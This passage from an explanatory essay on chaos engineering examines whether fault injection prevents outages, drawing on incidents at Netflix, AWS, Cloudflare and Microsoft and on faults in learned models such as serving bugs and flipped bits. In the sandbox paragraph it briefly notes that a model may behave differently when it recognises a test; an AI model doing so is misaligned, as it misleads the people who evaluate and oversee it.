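All of them also need a fault model, the list of faults an experimenter is prepared to inject. In the example with two servers, the list contains dead servers and lost broadcasts. No combination of these faults represents server A confirming that it has saved the data when it has not. A language model may suggest faults that engineers would not have thought of, but ChaosEater could choose only from those that its injection tool, Chaos Mesh, supported.

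Alvaro and Tymon argue that engineers need to inject only a few kinds of fault. Whatever the reason a service breaks, the service calling it receives only an error, a corrupted reply or a delay. They think ordinary tests can cover errors and corrupted replies, and they conjecture that injecting delays between services would find most of the remaining bugs in fault handling. Their argument calls for caution, because most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues collected began with a plain error that ordinary tests could have triggered but had not.

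The test of success matters most when engineers work backwards, because each result determines which experiments come next. Suppose they used this method on the online shop whose backup held eight-month-old records. The tool would disable the main server, the backup would take over, and the order page would load. If the tool checked only that the page loaded, it would record the backup as a working alternative. From then on, it would disable the main server only together with the backup, skipping the one experiment that could reveal the fault. If it instead checked that the page still showed an order placed a minute earlier, it would find the fault on the first attempt.

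## What has fault injection missed?

Fault injection has exposed many weaknesses before customers ran into them, but it is harder to show that it reduces outages at the companies using it. Most of the evidence comes from companies that practise it or sell tools for it, and some of the best-known practitioners have still had serious outages.

### Does it reduce outages?

Netflix had mixed results in 2012, while it was running Chaos Monkey. In June, a storm cut the power to one of Amazon's availability zones, and Netflix customers in the Americas had trouble for about three hours. Netflix came through another Amazon outage that autumn "quite well", according to Edberg and Tseitlin (2012). On Christmas Eve, a fault in Amazon's load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers, kept traffic from reaching Netflix's programs, although Netflix's *Isthmus* (2013) reports that the programs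 themselves were healthy. We can't judge chaos engineering from either of these last two outages, because we don't know how Netflix would have fared without it.

Companies may also describe their own tools generously. *Lessons Netflix Learned From The AWS Storm* (Orzell and Tseitlin, 2012) lists Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an availability zone, among the things that "worked well" in the June outage. It says the outage showed a need for more such tools, but doesn't mention anything Chaos Gorilla had found or prevented. SiliconANGLE's *What We can Learn from What Netflix Learned from the AWS Failure* (2012) then reported that Netflix credited the Simian Army with "working extremely well through the storm".

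Vendor surveys cover more companies. Gremlin surveyed more than 400 people and added data from its own product, according to InfoQ (2021). In Gremlin's *State of Chaos Engineering*, teams that often run experiments have more than 99.9% availability, which allows up to 8.8 hours of downtime a year. In its press release for the same survey, Gremlin gives the figure as 99.99% or higher, which allows less than an hour, and reports more than 500 responses.

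Even the correct figure would show only a correlation. A company with good monitoring and spare engineers is more likely both to run experiments and to stay online. Gremlin's chief executive also cites a figure from Gartner, a research firm, but it is only a forecast that 80% of organisations using chaos engineering in a certain way would cut their average repair time by 90% by 2023.

*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) examined 96 academic and practitioner sources. The most common kind of academic paper proposed a new tool or technique, typically without testing it fully in practice. Many of the measures collected in the review, such as response time and error rate, compare a system during an experiment with the same system in normal operation. They show how much the injected fault harmed the system, but not whether the company later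 had fewer outages.

In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues classified the advice in 50 practitioner sources, 32 of them from vendors. They mention an earlier analysis by Tucker and others that used historical data, not a trial, to estimate when chaos engineering could benefit a business. Neither review lists a controlled comparison of outage rates among its main findings.

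A fair test would randomly assign half of the services to start fault injection now and the other half to start a year later. This would take a large company little extra work, because its chaos engineers cannot start with every service at once and could choose the order at random. The teams that wait should spend the same number of hours on other reliability work, such as load tests, because any team that spends a month looking for weaknesses will probably find some. Someone who doesn't know which group a service belongs to should decide what counts as an outage, and the count must include outages that the experiments cause.

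Outages are rare, so the test would have to be large. Suppose an average service has 0.5 serious outages a year, and fault injection would cut this by 30%, to 0.35. With the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 + 0.35) / (0.5 − 0.35)² ≈ 300

services, observed for a year. The real number would be higher, because one outage can take down dozens of services at once, and a repair to a shared database protects both groups. Only a few companies are big enough to run this test alone.

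### The wrong kind of fault

Until somebody runs such a test, real outages at least show which weaknesses companies overlooked. In the Netflix incident mentioned earlier, a service's servers were missing from the internal directory. Basiri and colleagues had injected errors into calls to that service and found that the rest of the system handled them, but their tool could produce only one type of error at each point in the code. A program that handles an error from a server may behave differently when it can't find a server to call. Engineers could have tested this by removing the servers from the directory.

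Amazon had a similar problem in October 2025, when its database service, DynamoDB, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. The disruption to Amazon's services lasted more than 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the customer support website switched to another region as planned, but it relied on a subsystem that held account details. Engineers had designed the website to bypass this subsystem if its responses failed, but the subsystem returned invalid responses and the website locked out legitimate customers. The website would probably have passed an experiment that cut off the subsystem, but making the subsystem return invalid responses could have exposed the fault.

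Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a faulty file used by a machine-learned model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The file lists the model's *features*, the traits it uses to make a prediction, and Cloudflare sends its servers a new copy every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the model used about 60 features and the program that runs it had room for 200. A change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows, which pushed the total past 200. The newer version of the program did not handle the resulting error and crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which made real visitors look like bots, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many of them.

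Shutting down servers at random would not have exposed this fault. An engineer who thought to supply a file with 201 features could have found it in minutes on one test machine. Cloudflare produced the file itself and checked it less strictly than input from users, but now plans to check both equally strictly.

The Cloudflare fault was also hard to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the servers might receive a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. A drill with an intermittent fault would have given them practice at diagnosing one.

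All three weaknesses are arguably what Alvaro and Tymon call corrupted replies, one of the few kinds of fault they think engineers need to consider. But a reply can be wrong in countless ways, so even a short list of fault types can leave a very large number of possible experiments.

### Too few servers at once

Netflix's outage in June 2012 depended on many servers failing together. When an Amazon zone lost power, the Netflix service that tracks healthy servers should have removed the dead ones from its list. But engineers had given it a fail-safe mode for network problems. If a large share of the servers seemed to fail at once, it stopped removing any until someone could investigate, so other programs kept calling dead servers. Amazon restored the power after 20 minutes, but Netflix's engineers found it slow and cumbersome to get the service out of fail-safe mode.

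The calls to dead servers also hung instead of failing immediately, which tied up the calling programs' threads, as in the earlier delay experiment. Orzell and Tseitlin describe the result as gridlock inside most of Netflix's services.

Chaos Monkey was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because losing one server at a time would not trigger the fail-safe. Chaos Gorilla could have revealed it, but only if engineers cut off a whole zone suddenly. If they shut down servers in an orderly way, each one might close its connections and remove itself from the list, so no calls would hang. Moving traffic out of a zone in stages, as Netflix did for a time, would also miss the problem. A more realistic test would discard all messages to and from the zone without warning.

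### Faults that need bad timing

The fault behind Amazon's 2025 outage appeared only when several events happened in an unlucky order. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly decides which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect from different zones, so that the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

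1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were long out of date, including the one now in use.

DynamoDB's entry was now empty, and the Enactors could not apply any further plans. Staff had to repair it by hand.

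Killing an Enactor would probably not have revealed the fault, because the other two would have carried on. To trigger it, engineers would have had to pause one after its check until its plan was very old, then let it continue just as another was cleaning up. A tool that injects faults at chosen moments, like SequenceFI, might do this on a test copy if someone suspected that the order of events mattered. Random delays could take a great many attempts to trigger the fault.

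Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 required three ordinary conditions to coincide with a software defect. It disrupted email, Teams and many other services in 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that made the email service's network gateway servers stop responding under increased load. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, Teams traffic had shifted to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft wrote that this combination would have caused no disruption without the defect. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that capacity had been reduced by 14% and that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers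 failed.

The defect was specific to a configuration that the email service used, so a test on standard Windows servers would have missed it. An off-peak experiment on the real gateways could have missed it too, and some practitioners whom Fossati and colleagues cite advise testing at those times to protect customers. Recreating all three conditions on the live system might have exposed the defect, but only by causing much the same outage. A safer test would increase the load on a few isolated gateways with the same configuration until they stopped responding.

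Software faults like these cause many large outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not cyberattacks.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Microsoft's engineers also struggled to bring the servers back. The company warned that restored servers "can become unresponsive again once they receive traffic" (quoted in Archer, 2026, *Microsoft's Massive Meltdown*). In another message, it said engineers were isolating some of the infrastructure, restarting it and letting traffic back in to see whether it stayed stable (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*).

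This resembles a *metastable failure*, in which a system stays broken after the trigger is gone, often because its own reactions keep it overloaded. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports that such failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and a finding that metastable failures accounted for at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade.

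In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a retry storm, a common example of a metastable failure. A server can answer 35 requests in each time step, and customers normally send 30. The customer's software resends an unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when customers are back to sending 30 new requests per step.

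As a simplified example, suppose a server can answer 35 requests a step and demand doubles from 30 to 60. The queue grows by 25 requests a step, reaching 100 after four steps. The server can still answer each of them within four steps, so no retries begin. When demand falls back to 30, the server can answer five extra requests a step and clears the queue in 20 steps.

Now suppose the surge lasts ten steps. The queue reaches at least 250 requests, and a new request waits about seven steps. By then the customer's software has sent it twice, so 30 new requests a step become at least 60. The server can answer only 35, so the queue keeps growing by at least 25 a step indefinitely, even though demand is back to normal. Many of the requests the server now handles are duplicates of ones it has already answered.

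Amazon's 2025 outage included a similar collapse. A program that manages Amazon's physical servers needs a temporary claim, or lease, on each one before anyone can start a new virtual machine there. DynamoDB was unreachable for more than two and a half hours, during which these leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the program's machines, and the program had all its leases again about three hours after the database recovered.

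An experiment that cut off the database for a few minutes would probably have missed this, since few leases would have expired. AWS has said it will build new tests of the recovery process.

Experiments on 1% of traffic are also unlikely to reveal a metastable failure, because the extra load fits into the system's spare capacity. In the simulated system, 1% of customers send 0.3 of the 30 requests in each step. If all of those fail and each leads to three retries, the load rises only to 30.9, well below the limit of 35. If each failed request led to one retry, about 17% of all requests would have to fail before the load reached 35.

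ChAP sends its experimental users to separate servers. Those servers might become overloaded, but 1% of users would add little load to the databases that everyone shares. ChAP may also stop the experiment before a backlog builds up. Afterwards it deletes the servers, so nobody learns whether they would have recovered. To find a metastable failure, engineers have to keep measuring after they remove the fault.

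A small copy of the system can help if engineers reduce traffic and capacity by the same proportion, because the retry storm depends on the ratio between them. But a copy with few machines probably would not have reproduced Amazon's lease problem, which arose because there were so many servers.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest repairs as well as tests. In their retry storm, making customers' software wait longer after each attempt prevents the collapse, and answering new requests before retries can also prevent it. They also propose proving that a design will recover from a given type of shock, which would not require engineers to find every fault first. They have applied their approach to three cases and call it a modest first step.

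### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has passed every experiment so far. If it would fail in a proportion p of such trials, and the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a record this long with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

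| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time needed at one run a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

Netflix moves a region's customers once a month. Sixty successful exercises over five years would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 20. Repeating the same experiment on an unchanged system adds less evidence than these figures imply, because the runs are not independent. If the system keeps changing, earlier passes are weaker evidence about the current system. The bound also assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 2%.

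The bound also applies only to faults like those the engineers drew. Suppose they have injected 300 random errors and delays without a failure, but 60% of real emergencies involve something else, such as an empty directory or an oversized file. The system might fail in 1% of the emergencies they tested for and, as far as the experiments show, in all the others. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as

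0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 100% ≈ 60%.

Another 3,000 clean runs with injected errors and delays would barely change this figure, but ten clean runs with faults drawn from the untested group would lower it to roughly 16%.

### False confidence and accidental outages

Chaos experiments may build more confidence than they justify. Building confidence is their stated aim in the O'Reilly book by Netflix's engineers, which is subtitled *Building Confidence in System Behavior through Experiments*. Owotogbe and colleagues found 18 sources for the warning that experiments give misleading results if they do not match the system. A team that has seen hundreds of experiments pass might also postpone a repair or cut back on other tests.

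Practitioners reply that an experiment is an attempt to disprove a prediction, and that passing it does not prove the system is safe. They also advise making experiments harder as confidence grows, and Owotogbe and colleagues stress that chaos engineering should supplement ordinary tests, not replace them. This is good advice, but teams may not follow it. Teams could make each experiment's limits harder to forget by recording, next to each pass, which faults they injected, how much traffic was involved and how long they watched after removing the fault.

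Experiments can also cause outages, as some have at Google and Netflix. A test may have caused an outage in November 2026 at Workday, whose software handles payroll and timekeeping for other organisations. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, writes that services at Workday's disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases, leaving inconsistent data. He links to a headline that attributes the outage to a backup test, but he could not find a public report from Workday. If a test was the cause, Workday would still have had to repair the data after stopping it.

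Practitioners disagree about how much of this risk to accept. Some recommend running experiments on a realistic copy of the system, while others, including IBM, argue that the live system gives the most accurate picture. Of the 50 sources that Fossati and colleagues classified, 35 discuss limiting the harm from experiments, but only 16 discuss running them on the live system.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much downtime the experiments cause and how much they prevent. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a year and one of them causes a 15-minute outage. Preventing a single three-hour outage every 12 years would offset that downtime. Many companies could probably achieve that, though they can only estimate how many outages their experiments prevent.

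## What changes when a component is a learned model?

A learned model runs on ordinary servers, which can crash, slow down or run out of memory. Engineers can test for this as Netflix did, by shutting down a server and checking that another takes over. It is harder to test for a model that replies on time and reports no error but gives a wrong answer in fluent prose. A chaos experiment that measured only response times and error rates would miss the wrong answer.

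Much of the method still works, including comparing two random groups of requests. But the steady state has to include answer quality, which is harder to measure than the number of videos started. The same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so each experiment needs many runs. Developers also change their models often, and some models take actions that nobody can reverse.

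### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models kept answering, but some of their answers were worse than before. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this long silent failure to three bugs in the software that served the models.

The first bug, which appeared on 5 August, sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing made it more common. The share peaked at 16% two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

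The second bug, on 25 August, was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. A language model produces text one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained syntax errors.

The third bug had been latent for months. At each step, the serving software picks from the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. In certain configurations, this method returned completely wrong results and could discard the most probable token. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that a token occasionally went missing and had added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed the deeper fault it had been hiding. The bug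 was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared, and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

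Anthropic's evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a method of scoring the answers, did not show the decline in Claude's performance, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. The published test for the third bug only printed its results.

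An average over all requests can hide a fault that affects few of them, as with Netflix's rare devices. Suppose, using invented rates, that Sonnet 4 gave a good answer 90% of the time on the right servers and 50% of the time on the wrong ones. The table shows how many graded answers engineers would need in each group to detect the fault, using the formula from the section on live users.

| Compared with normal service | Good answers | Answers needed per group |
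|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 89.7% | about 140,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 83.6% | about 435 |
| Misrouted requests only | 50% | about 17 |

Evaluating each group of servers separately would therefore have been far more sensitive than evaluating the service as a whole.

Fault injection could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's monitoring before August. Engineers could have deliberately misrouted some test requests and waited to see whether anyone noticed. They could also have made a test server discard the most probable token in one answer out of a hundred, then run the usual evaluations. If the faulty server scored the same as a normal one, the evaluations could not detect that kind of fault. These experiments would not have found the bug in the approximate method, but they would have shown Anthropic that such a bug could go unnoticed for weeks.

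After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the live service. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Testers call whatever decides whether an outcome was correct an *oracle*. Netflix had an easy one, since a video either starts or does not.

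The most dependable oracle for an AI agent is an exact check of the end state. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on tasks such as booking a flight. An agent passes if the simulated booking system shows a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name, regardless of what the agent writes. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what its author thought of. An agent that booked the right flight but told the passenger the wrong departure time would still pass.

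*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) uses a more detailed check for an agent that repairs faults in a group of servers. The agent earns 0.2 points for detecting the fault, 0.3 for the right diagnosis, 0.3 for a repair and 0.2 for causing no new damage. The test can require a repair to last for a set time, so that a brief recovery does not count. It also records failures of the test software separately, because a broken fault injector would otherwise lower the agent's score. The total alone does not distinguish an agent that diagnoses a fault but cannot repair it from one that repairs it after a wrong diagnosis, since both can score 0.7.

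Many answers, such as a summary of a contract, leave no end state to check. People can judge these and notice omissions that no rule anticipated. But a person who spends three minutes on each answer needs 34 hours to grade 680 of them. Graders also disagree with one another, and they can overlook fluently written mistakes, as the doctors in the study of planted errors did.

A language model can grade thousands of answers quickly, but it may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote them. If both run on the same servers, one fault could damage both the answers and the grades (a common-mode failure). Using another supplier's model on separate machines reduces both risks. Engineers can test any grader, human or model, by planting mistakes for it to find.

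A grader's mistakes make a real decline harder to see. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones. If the true success rate is 90%, the grader reports

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%.

If the true rate falls five points to 85%, the rate measured by the grader falls only 3.75 points, to 83.75%. Engineers then need about 1,370 answers per group to detect the change, compared with about 680 with a perfect grader.

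Real users' questions rarely come with correct answers. Engineers can instead regularly send a few questions with known answers through the live service and plot the score over time, as Netflix did with video starts. Users' complaints and repeated requests are also useful but noisy signals.

Even so, an automatic stop based on answer quality will be slower than Netflix's, which usually acted within two or three minutes. At one graded answer a second in each group, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes more than 11 minutes. A fall to 50% would take about 20 seconds to detect, so the stop can still protect users from the worst faults.

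### Random answers and frequent updates

Most services let a model choose at random among the probable tokens, so one run says little about how a fault affects it. For the fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

runs with the fault and another 680 without it. Testing ten faults against one shared control group takes 11 × 680 = 7,480 runs.

The 680 runs should cover many different tasks, because running 20 tasks 34 times each gives little information about any other task. Repeating each task a few times is still worthwhile, because agents with the same 90% average success rate can differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. If every run has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) will succeed five times in a row, whereas if one task in ten always fails and the rest always succeed, 90% will.

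Published experiments are often much smaller. Gupta ran each type of fault 80 times and singled out one as the most harmful because the success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, a difference of two runs.

Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent repaired servers better when it had records of past incidents. Their early estimates, based on small samples, overstated the effects about threefold. This is a common problem because, with few runs, an effect looks convincing only if chance has exaggerated it. In a larger test, the average improvement across three kinds of incident was 3.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had written down beforehand which results would lead them to continue, cut back or abandon the idea, so they could not change the criteria afterwards.

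Engineers can remove most of the randomness by making the software choose the most probable token every time. They can then ask the same question with and without a fault and attribute any difference to the fault. Small differences can still appear without a fault, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the calculations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, although it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A much smaller rounding difference can change which token is chosen if two are almost equally probable.

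An update to the model, its instructions or the software around it can make all these results obsolete. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that again made answers worse. One was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

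Another change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the software delete it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test. To expose it, a test would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. Even then, an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions.

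Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends rerunning failure tests after every change in an agent's behaviour, and blocking the release if the agent handles failures worse than before. A company that rents its model may not know when the supplier has changed something, so it also needs to repeat a small set of tests on a fixed schedule.

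### Actions that cannot be undone

After a failed Netflix experiment, most affected customers could press play again. But by the time someone stops an experiment on an agent, the agent may already have emailed a customer, deleted a file or paid an invoice.

Engineers can make some of an agent's actions reversible. Software by Odmark and colleagues saves the state of the servers before the agent makes a risky change, monitors the service for a few seconds, and restores the saved state if the service gets worse. After two reversals in one exercise, the software pauses the next attempt until a person has reviewed it. This works for three kinds of configuration setting. It would not catch harm that took an hour to appear, and it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

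Engineers therefore test many agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy with invented customers and imitation tools. Failures there don't harm anyone, but the sandbox lacks much of what makes live experiments informative. Anthropic's misrouting, for example, depended on how the live service distributed its requests. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. AWS describes a staging copy shared by several teams, which catches new faults sooner, and a separate copy for chaos experiments, which limits the damage from exploratory tests.

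A compromise is to copy real requests to a second agent and record its tool calls without carrying them out. This tests the agent's first decision on real requests. But if the agent tries to issue a refund, for example, the test software has to make up the payment system's reply, and everything the agent does next depends on that reply. The method is therefore better for testing single decisions than long tasks. To test long tasks, engineers could let the agent act on real accounts owned by the company itself, with a low spending limit.

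### What one flipped bit can do

Faults can also change the numbers inside a model. A language model contains millions or billions of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer stores each one as a row of bits. Radiation, unstable voltage or a defective chip can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If this produces a wrong result without triggering an alarm, engineers call it *silent data corruption*. Many memory chips correct single flipped bits, but they can't correct a processor's calculation errors.

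The effect depends on which bit flips. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction M. The value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128).

A weight of 0.75 equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and M is 64 (1000000). The table shows the effect of flipping one of the weight's bits.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
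| Lowest fraction bit | 0.754 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit, 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit, 1 to 0 | 0.00000000000000000004 |
| Highest exponent bit, 0 to 1 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flips in the exponent bits, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For bit 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸.

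A model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs at each step. If one weight shrinks almost to zero, the sum loses one small term and the answer will probably stay the same. If the weight grows to 10³⁸, its term dominates the sum, and the next multiplication may exceed the largest number the number format can hold. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight between −2 and 2 makes the weight enormous, because that bit is 0 in all weights in this range.

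Researchers had studied such faults in smaller neural networks with tools such as Ares (2018) and TensorFI. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that language models are so large that most older tools could not finish injecting faults in a reasonable time. They made the injection step more than 1,000 times faster.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion weights. They altered either a weight or an intermediate result and tested the models on 13 sets of tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 on mathematics and programming. But flipping the highest exponent bit lowered the score of Phi, a Microsoft model, from 84.0% to 62.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Flipping other bits gave scores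 between 80.5% and 92.9%. A flipped bit is unlikely to improve a model by nine points, so these figures must be noisy, but the 21-point fall is much larger than the nine-point rise.

Huang and colleagues used a different 16-bit format, float16, which has only five exponent bits. The same flip in float16 turns 0.75 into 49,152 instead of 2.6 × 10³⁸, which helps explain why they found that models recovered from flips better in float16 than in bfloat16.

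A fault's effect also depended on where and when it occurred. Faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm, because few calculations remained to dampen them. On multiple-choice questions, a fault after the first token made almost no difference, since that token was the answer. In a larger version of Phi, only 20–30% of the specialised parts were active during two of the tests. A flipped bit in an inactive part's weights is a latent fault, which does no harm until a question activates that part.

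The researchers also tested a defence that generates the first token twice and starts again if the two differ. It caught 82% of the computation faults that lowered accuracy and added 3.4% to the wait for the first token. It mostly missed faults that had corrupted the stored context, because both attempts used the same corrupted data.

When Wen and colleagues flipped only a few bits, the models' wrong answers were mostly coherent text with faulty reasoning. As the number of flips grew, the models produced gibberish instead. The change was abrupt in programming tasks, where all the corrupted answers were gibberish above one flip per billion bits.

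The lowest bit-flip rates are more worrying because they can produce faulty reasoning, which is harder for a monitoring program to detect than gibberish. The evidence is also weakest at these rates. At the lowest rate in the study, one flip per trillion bits, a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has only about a 12% chance of containing any flipped bit, so some of the faulty reasoning at that rate was probably the models' ordinary mistakes on hard mathematics problems.

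Altering weights directly also leaves out some effects of a real hardware fault. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions of a running graphics processor, which could also crash the program. They ran six models 4,000 times each, with one to eight faults per run, and sorted the outcomes into no effect, silent corruption and crash. Their oracle was a fault-free run, and they counted any difference from its tokens as silent corruption. This comparison is exact, but it treats a harmless change of wording the same as a wrong answer.

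### Corruption during training

A fault during training can do more lasting damage, because the wrong numbers can become part of the finished model. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites Meta's report of six such incidents in a 54-day training run. These figures leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

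Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models while flipping bits during matrix multiplications, which usually take up much of the training time. In their first experiment, they injected faults into about 10% of 1,000 training steps. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected how well the model predicted text. Some of these flips made its predictions worse, and others produced invalid numbers.

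Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software calculates how to adjust the weights. Faults in the backward pass did more harm. The overall size of the adjustments, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs. Such jumps are easy to detect, and the researchers found that repeating the latest training step could largely repair the damage.

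Xia and colleagues found a fault in the forward pass that is harder to notice. They injected faults into one training step in a hundred, altering 100,000 numbers each time, and tracked the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Faults in many parts of the model caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the numbers that determine how much one token influences another caused only a small jump, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Looking only for spikes in the loss would therefore miss the most damaging faults, so Xia and colleagues calculate the token-influence numbers twice and compare the results. This check and their other safeguards together slow training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

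Both teams injected far more faults than real machines are likely to produce, so the experiments show what corruption can do but not how often it will do so. The injected faults may also differ in kind from real ones. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied training on data-centre machines known to be faulty. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, checking matrix multiplications mostly failed to catch the corruption in that study, which suggests that the faults were elsewhere in the chips. Altenbernd's team injected faults only into matrix multiplications, so a detector that performs well against those faults could miss many of the real ones, just as Netflix's injected errors missed the empty directory.

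### Changed inputs

A model with perfect weights can still fail if its input data changes. In an example from AWS, another team changes the format of the data an agent receives. The agent's code is intact and every service responds, but the agent does its work incorrectly.

Suppose a model estimates delivery times from distances in kilometres, and an update starts sending miles. A 10-kilometre trip arrives as 6.2, which is a plausible distance, so a check for impossible values would not catch it. A check on the average might, because the average would suddenly fall by 38%. Engineers can test these checks by converting the units in a copy of the data and seeing whether an alarm goes off. They can also blank out a column or supply yesterday's figures.

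Harmless changes to a request can also make an agent fail. Gupta reworded requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. Success fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160). The difference is probably real, although the runs covered only 20 tasks. Ordinary customers would run into this weakness every day, even with nothing in the system broken.

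## How do AI agents behave when their tools fail?

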